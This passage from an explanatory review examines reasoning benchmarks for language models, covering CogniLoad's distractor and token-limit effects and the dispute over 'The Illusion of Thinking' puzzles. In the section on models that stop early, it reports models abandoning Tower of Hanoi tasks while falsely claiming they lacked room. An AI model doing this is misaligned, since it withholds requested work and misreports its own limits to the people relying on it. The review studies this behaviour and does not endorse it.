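Adding 200 distractors to the first puzzle lowers gpt-5's predicted accuracy by 7 points, and adding 200 relevant statements lowers it by 21. For Llama-70B, the two additions lower predicted accuracy by about the same amount. Distractors may matter more than the shallow U-shape suggests, because the regression attributes much of their effect to length. The predictions come from a formula that ignores interactions and guessing, so the next step would be to compare the actual scores for these combinations.

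### Four changes in one difficulty setting

When $d$ rises from 3 to 10, so do the number of people, the number of attributes per person, and the maximum number of conditions or changes in a statement. The number of possible values for an attribute rises from 4 to about 10. The opening description grows from 9 facts to 100, and the statements get longer. A lower score at $d=10$ could come from any of these changes, or from the lower chance of guessing correctly.

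Giving each property its own setting would separate their effects. If the numbers of people, attributes and values and the complexity of statements each had two levels, a full factorial design would have 16 combinations, far fewer than the 140 that Kaiser and colleagues tested. The lower number of attributes would have to be large enough for the more complex statements, since a statement can't check more attributes than each person has.

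The number of people would be an especially useful setting. A solver who follows only Anna can ignore what everyone else is wearing, so adding people while keeping the number and form of the statements the same should not affect the result. If a model does worse with more people, it may be keeping track of everyone. Correcting scores for guessing would account for the number of possible values.

### Running out of tokens

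Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Kaiser and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens for each puzzle and its solution together, and counted an answer as wrong if the model reached the limit. This makes little difference for Llama-70B. At 250 statements, it reached the limit in 80 of 3,500 attempts and gave a wrong answer in about 2,500. For the Gemini models, the limit accounts for most of the failures. These are the outcomes at 250 statements:

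| Model | Reached the limit | Finished, wrong | Finished, right | Right among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-pro | 268 | 10 | 72 | 88% |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 280 | 20 | 50 | 71% |
| gpt-5 | 32 | 52 | 266 | 84% |
| o3 | 24 | 88 | 236 | 73% |

Gemini-2.5-pro has the highest accuracy on the puzzles it finished, but these were probably easier than the ones it didn't finish. Without the token limit, its score could be between 21%, if it failed every unfinished puzzle, and 97%, if it solved them all. The limit also explains most of its decline with difficulty. Between $d=1$ and $d=10$, its wrong answers rose only from 5 to 9 out of 280, while it ran out of tokens 88 times instead of 10.

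*Beyond Accuracy* separates these failures by expressing accuracy as the share of puzzles a model finishes multiplied by its accuracy on those it finishes. The model gemini-2.5-pro finished 77% of all puzzles and got 97% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 75%. Another model, o4-mini, reached almost the same accuracy, 76%, by finishing 98% and getting 78% of those right. It also wrote less than half as much, averaging 6,232 tokens to gemini-2.5-pro's 14,416.

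Kaiser and colleagues chose the output limit to fit the model with the smallest capacity, and warn that a different limit could change how often models reach it. Repeating the longest puzzles with several limits would show how much of the fall in accuracy comes from models running out of output space. The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking" also involves output limits.

### Distractors around a fixed problem

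CogniLoad's puzzles are artificial, so it matters whether models that do well on them also do well on other tests. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the ranking of 14 open-weight models on CogniLoad correlated at 0.59 with their ranking on GSM8K's human-written problems. With so few models, the 95% range is wide, from 0.04 to 0.93. GSM8K's problems are also short, so this comparison doesn't show whether CogniLoad predicts performance on long documents like those in LongBench.

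Another way to study distractors is to keep a problem fixed and change what surrounds it, as Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) do in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*. Their longer prompts keep all the distractors from the shorter ones and add more. On average, the five small open models they tested coped fairly well with moderate numbers of distractors in maths problems and in chains of facts. The models did worse on analogies with a hidden rule, where each distractor gives examples of a different rule. When Gupta and colleagues kept the number of distractors fixed but made them more similar to the problem, accuracy fell on maths and especially on analogies.

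Gupta and colleagues also found that average accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1% when they mixed the steps of a maths problem with those of the distractors, without adding any content. CogniLoad's results for length may therefore depend on presenting every update in the order it happens.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to 11 existing datasets, including tests of reasoning, answering from documents and using software tools. They compared the original questions with versions that included a random document, an unrelated conversation or a "hard negative", a text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Hard negatives lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score by 38%, while random documents lowered it by 9%. The effect varied widely between tasks. Gemini's score fell from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition mathematics but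 from 84.0% to 33.0% on one test of answering from several documents.

The paper's abstract reports drops of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art models", but that figure is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model. It is also calculated with the harmonic mean, which gives low scores much more influence than an ordinary average does. The model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2% to 0.8%, which sharply lowers the harmonic mean. With an ordinary average of the same 11 scores, the drop is about 45% for the small model and 29% for Gemini.

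Lee and colleagues removed distractors that helped with the answer, but some of those left may still give a reader good reason to change it. Critics raised the same objection to GSM-Symbolic's irrelevant statements. Such distractors could partly explain the large drop on questions about documents, since a reader may be unable to tell that a plausible extra document is unreliable.

The reasoning models also wrote more and were less accurate when a distractor was more similar to the question. They didn't write more when the distractor was longer, so they were probably treating similar text as relevant. Lee and colleagues sorted existing distractors by similarity, so other differences between the distractors may also contribute.

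These studies, including the ones published in 2026, tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may understate what current models can do. gpt-5 already scores 96% on puzzles with 100 statements, so testing stronger models will probably require a higher token limit and puzzles with more than 250 statements, which CogniLoad can generate.

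## Puzzle environments and the dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A CogniLoad puzzle ends with a single question, so a wrong answer doesn't show where the model went wrong. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) instead asked models for every move that solves a puzzle and used a program to check each one. The Apple team, several of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic, concluded that even models trained to reason at length fail completely once a puzzle is complex enough. Critics replied that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others mainly tested how long an answer a model could write without a mistake.

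### From competition problems to puzzles

The team first compared two reasoning models with counterparts that answer more directly. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Both models in a pair could use the same total number of tokens on each problem. On MATH-500, a fixed set of mathematics problems, reasoning gave little advantage. The advantage was larger on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and larger still on the 2025 problems.

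Reasoning may help more on harder problems, or the models may have seen fewer of the newer problems in training. People did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, while the models did worse, which suggests contamination like that suspected with GSM8K. But nobody can make a competition problem harder without changing anything else about it, so Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles with an adjustable size $N$.

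In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides by sliding forward into the only empty space or jumping over one checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

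| Puzzle | What $N$ counts | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | $2^N-1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each colour | $(N+1)^2-1$ |
| River Crossing | Pairs of actor and agent | Depends on $N$ and the size of the boat |
| Blocks World | Blocks | Roughly proportional to $N$ |

The researchers also tested o3-mini and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. They analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens, and kept only answers in the requested format. An answer counted as correct if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, even if a shorter solution existed.

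### Three ranges of difficulty

On small puzzles, the models without extended reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and produced less text. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

The results for the smallest puzzles may be less informative because a model could solve some of them by copying from the prompt. Three of the four prompts illustrate the answer format with a complete solution to a small case (three disks, one checker of each colour, and two pairs crossing the river).

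As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote more before answering. Near the size where their accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, although most had plenty of tokens left. The decline was steepest for o3-mini and milder for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this decline as a basic limit on how far these models can use extra computation.

The simulator could also check the solutions that Claude tried in its reasoning. With up to four disks, Claude often found a correct solution early and then proposed wrong ones. With five to seven disks, later attempts were slightly better than earlier ones. With eight or more, almost all attempts were wrong.

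The researchers also tested models with the solution method in the prompt. Following a method should take less work than finding one, but accuracy in the Tower of Hanoi collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. Models may already know the famous method for this puzzle, so the researchers repeated the test with Checker Jumping and again saw no meaningful improvement. This second test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Checker Jumping procedure tries possible moves one after another and backs up from dead ends. A model following it still has to search for the solution, whereas the Tower of Hanoi procedure leads straight to the correct moves.

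### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. (Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, give the general rule. A boat for $k$ people can take $N$ pairs across only if

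$$k\ge 4\quad\text{or}\quad N\le 2k-1.$$

A three-person boat can get at most five pairs across the river. "The Illusion of Thinking" used that boat in puzzles with six or more pairs and scored every model as having failed them.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues kept only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They replied that most models already failed at three pairs, which need 11 crossings, and made their first error as early as the fourth crossing. The impossible puzzles therefore can't explain the collapse, although they made the range of failures look wider than it was.

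The remaining puzzles still don't form a clean scale of difficulty. The boat holds two people for up to three pairs and three people for larger groups, so going from three pairs to four changes both the number of pairs and the boat's capacity. Under the puzzle's rules, a two-person boat can get at most three pairs across.

### How much room a solution needs

Lawsen's other main objection concerns the length of the answers. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi, and a move takes about 10 tokens to write. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, but thirteen need 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit.

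Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, well below this limit. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised version. They add that the first illegal move usually came early, around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. Running out of tokens can't directly cause a mistake that early.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a few trials. This shows that the models could produce the general method, but such programs are common on the web. Shojaee and colleagues object to using programs because a model can reproduce a familiar one without working through the puzzle.

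### A sharp fall from small errors

Even if a model has enough room, small errors add up. If it gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect $N$-disk solution is

$$P=p^{\,2^N-1}.$$

The table shows what happens when $p$ stays the same at every size.

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions at 99.9% per move | Perfect solutions at 99.33% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
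| 5 | 31 | 97% | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | Almost 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0.03% | Almost 0 |

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time solves about a third of the ten-disk puzzles and practically none with 13 disks, even though its reasoning hasn't changed. Each added disk roughly squares the chance of success, so accuracy falls sharply once it is well below 100%.

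The last column matches a published result. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, and its accuracy collapsed at nine disks. A constant reliability of 99.33% per move would give a success rate of 18% at eight disks and 3% at nine, so there would be a more than 40% chance that 25 attempts at nine disks would all fail.

Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the failures by setting R1's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable token at every step. It then failed at eight disks, slightly earlier than before. This makes random sampling an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out accumulating errors, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

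A constant error rate per move doesn't fit every result. Claude made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. If the error rate were the same at both sizes, the first error should come at about the same move on average. Single attempts vary widely by chance, so this difference is convincing only if it appears in averages over many attempts.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that constant, independent errors fit the data poorly. They propose that small errors in how a model directs its attention are correlated and build up with the length of the task, $c$, until one produces a wrong token. In a simple case of their formula, accuracy is

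$$a=1-e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where $r$ measures the model's error rate. If such a model is right half the time at some length, it is right 94% of the time at half that length and 16% at twice the length. Constant reliability would give 71% and 25%. The fall can thus be even sharper than in the table without any sudden change in the model.

To test this, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first $c$ moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They labelled the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution wouldn't help, and gave the models a rule for choosing which disk to move. Accuracy still collapsed as $c$ increased, and the formula fitted the results well. Since the number of disks never changed, the decline must come from the length of the answer. The fit is weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because the formula has two adjustable numbers for each model and task.

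Raju and Netrapalli agree with Shojaee and colleagues that these models can't reliably carry out a long procedure, even when the prompt supplies it, but the two groups disagree about whether to call this a failure of reasoning.

### Models that stop early

Lawsen suggests that models also stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. As evidence, the comment quotes a Tower of Hanoi answer in which the model stopped and wrote that it wanted to avoid making the answer too long.

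Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured how often this happens. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, then used a panel of language models to identify failures in which the tested model abandoned the task and claimed that it lacked room. These made up 73.4% of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.3% for DeepSeek-R1, the two main reasoning models in the Apple study. The share was 41.6% for Kimi K2 Thinking, 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

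This supports Lawsen's suggestion for some models, but a model that gave up might still have made a mistake if it had continued. Most of the newer Claude's failures were unsuccessful attempts rather than refusals. The result is also compatible with the early illegal moves that Shojaee and colleagues found. They excluded answers in the wrong format, which may have removed many of the refusals.

Igbinedion and colleagues reduced such refusals by more than half by training the model further on successful reasoning that contained no claims about lack of room. The tendency to stop therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed limit of the model. It is less clear whether this tendency explains the shorter reasoning on large puzzles, because incorrect answers with such claims used more tokens than incorrect answers without them.

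### Repeating the two disputed puzzles

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials per setting. To keep Tower of Hanoi answers short, they asked for only a few moves at a time and began each new prompt from the position the model had reached. In another version, two copies of the model took turns proposing moves and shared a record of the game.

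Both methods failed consistently at about eight disks. The pair of models did worse than the single one and began to struggle at four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal. A method with a true success rate of up to about 30% could still fail all ten trials, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain.

The stepwise result is good evidence that a limit on the length of one answer doesn't explain the failures. It is weaker evidence against accumulating errors as the cause, because an eight-disk puzzle still needs at least 255 moves, however many prompts are used. At 99.33% reliability per move, the chance of getting all 255 right would be 18%.

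The researchers used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, with boats for two to four people and up to 100 pairs. Gemini had little trouble when the boat held two, including on the three-pair puzzle that most of the models Apple tested had failed, so not all reasoning models in 2025 failed it.

Gemini also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Despite its size, this puzzle is easy because a simple pattern solves it: two pairs cross, one pair returns, and the cycle repeats. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, and the last pairs arrive after $2\times98+1=197$ crossings. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three, which need more careful planning.

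Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain this by saying that five pairs lie between two easier ranges, and that larger groups in the same boat have more possible solutions. But by their own rule, those larger groups have no solution. Their results do show that a puzzle with more pairs can be easier if the boat is bigger.

### Newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. The models included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both from late 2025. The researchers report that accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell abruptly on larger ones, often by more than 50%, and that longer reasoning did not reliably help.

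"The Illusion of Thinking" interprets abrupt declines in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching, on the expectation that the accuracy of a model that truly reasons would decline gradually. But the paper also uses the formula $p^L$ for the probability of completing a solution with $L$ moves, where $p$ is the probability of getting each move right. This formula predicts an abrupt decline in the Tower of Hanoi even if the model handles every move in the same way.

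*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found a similar decline on a different task with two frontier models, called Sol and Opus in the paper. Without tools, Sol solved 1 of 100 problems at a depth of 255 steps, and Opus solved none. When the models could write and run code, they solved 44 of 50 deep problems (88%). Newer models can therefore still fail at long calculations that they could do by running code, but this result doesn't show how they would do on the Apple puzzles.

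### Checking the simulator before the model

A breadth-first search can determine whether a puzzle has a solution. It lists every position reachable in one move, then in two, and continues until it finds the goal or runs out of new positions. In River Crossing, each of the $2N$ people and the boat can be on either bank, so six pairs have at most $2^{13}=8{,}192$ positions. A computer can search these almost instantly, and the search would have shown that a boat for three was too small. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses such searches to verify the shortest solutions to its puzzles.

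The scoring program needs tests too, including deliberately illegal answers. In the Checker Jumping puzzle that Utsho and colleagues used, a checker may jump only over one of the other colour. Their published scoring procedure checks only that the space being jumped isn't empty, so it would accept a jump over a checker of the same colour. The scoring should also match the instructions. Apple's prompt for Blocks World specified the fewest possible moves, but the scorer accepted any valid solution. Lawsen notes that finding the shortest solution can be much harder than finding any valid one, so a model that followed the prompt might have done unnecessary work.

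To make sure the token limit leaves enough room for a full answer, the author can multiply the number of moves by the tokens per move and add an allowance for reasoning. The results should separate illegal moves, answers cut off at the limit (which also affected CogniLoad), and answers the model ended early. If a model answers that a puzzle is impossible, the author should check whether that is correct.

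The number of moves is also a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles, since Claude nearly always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed the 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models may have seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training, and say that they use size mainly to compare results within one puzzle. Even within one puzzle, a larger size can mean a longer answer, a harder choice at each move, or both. A researcher could separate these by giving the model positions from the middle of correct solutions and asking only for the next move. If accuracy on single moves falls as disks are added, the larger puzzle is harder at each step, and if it stays the same, the longer answer explains the collapse.
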